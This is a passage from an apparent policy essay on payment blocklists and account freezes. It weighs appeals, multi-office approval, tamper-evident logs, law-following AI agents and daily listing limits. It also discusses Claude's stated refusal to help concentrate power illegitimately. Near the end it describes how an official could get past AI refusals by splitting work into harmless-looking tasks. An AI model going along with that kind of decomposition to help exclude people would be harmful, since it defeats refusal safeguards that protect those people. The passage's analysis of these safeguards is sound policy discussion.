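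The new record should help a buyer whose agent orders the wrong thing. It might also give card networks information they now lack, because an ordinary authorisation request does not name the title being bought. If the new record does, and the network can read it, the network could block one comic and leave the rest of the shop alone. This would prevent overreactions like the one that hid itch.io's whole adult catalogue, but it would also make it practical to ban a single book everywhere. Both effects depend on how much of the record each company can see.

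### Safeguards against control by a few

A safeguard may have to protect customers whom a screening system flags by mistake, or people whom someone in charge has chosen to exclude. Appeals to the payment company mainly help the first group.

Payment companies could afford to have people hear appeals. In the earlier example, spending half an hour on each of the 49,995 innocent customers would take about 25,000 hours and cost about $750,000 at $30 an hour, or 7.5 cents per account on the app. In an open letter, EFF and other groups asked PayPal and Venmo for meaningful notice, timely appeals and regular public reports on the accounts they freeze and close. Notice matters most, because the poetry teacher can't explain the word "Persian" if the company hasn't told him that the word is the problem. The person who hears the appeal also needs the authority to overrule the software.

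No bank employee has the authority to overrule a government's list, so a person whom officials have listed on purpose needs to appeal to a court or another body that those officials do not control.

Requiring several people to approve a decision makes deliberate abuse harder. Suppose three offices must approve every addition to a payment blocklist, and each has a 10 percent chance of approving an unlawful one. If they decide independently, all three will approve it only 0.1 percent of the time. If they all answer to the same minister or rely on the same AI system for advice, the chance may stay close to 10 percent. Multiple approvals help only if the offices have different superiors and different sources of information.

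**Tamper-evident logs** make it hard to change records unnoticed. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Somebody outside the organisation must hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, or the people in charge could rewrite the whole log undetected. Mastercard's new record covers what a customer authorised, but a log that protected excluded customers would have to record every refusal, the rule behind it and the person who approved the rule. A judge could later use that log to find out who had ordered an unlawful freeze. This might make the person hesitate, though the log itself could not block the freeze.

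AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the resistance that automation removes. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI agents in important roles, especially in government, refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They think this is now practical because current systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so nobody has to translate each law into code. If ordered to freeze 10,000 protesters' accounts, such a system would look for the legal authority to do so and refuse if it found none.

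Law-following AI would place legal duties directly on AI agents. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies its central innovation as giving agents duties without the full rights of a legal person. These duties would be of little use without testing. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before giving agents any power, governments should verify that they obey the law even when told to break it. The idea is still at an early stage, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe it as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

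A system that only obeys the law also won't prevent exclusions that the law authorises. The American sanctions on the judges in The Hague rest on an executive order, so a law-following system at an American bank would probably apply them unless a court struck them down. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks and even where existing laws fail to prevent it. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can check the power, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

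That could stop some lawful abuses, but it also gives a private company's idea of legitimacy a great deal of influence. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argues that a real constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. Because Anthropic wrote the document and trains Claude, a bank that used Claude to review accounts would gain a check on its own managers but come to depend on Anthropic's managers.

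A determined official can also avoid using a capable AI system, since a simple program can check customers against a list and has no way to refuse. The official could use a more capable system to compile the list but divide the work into tasks that look harmless, such as sorting payment notes by topic. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could contribute to a serious harm without knowing it. Refusal by AI is therefore most useful for work that needs judgment and context, such as tracing a movement's donors, and least useful for the final step of blocking them.

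A legal limit on speed might work better for that last step. If officials could add no more than 50 people a day to a payment blacklist without a judge's approval, listing 10,000 would take 200 days, long enough for newspapers and courts to notice. The limit would need exceptions, since a government responding to an invasion may want to list hundreds of foreign companies at once. The limit could apply only to the government's own citizens and residents, who are also the people most likely to vote against the government.
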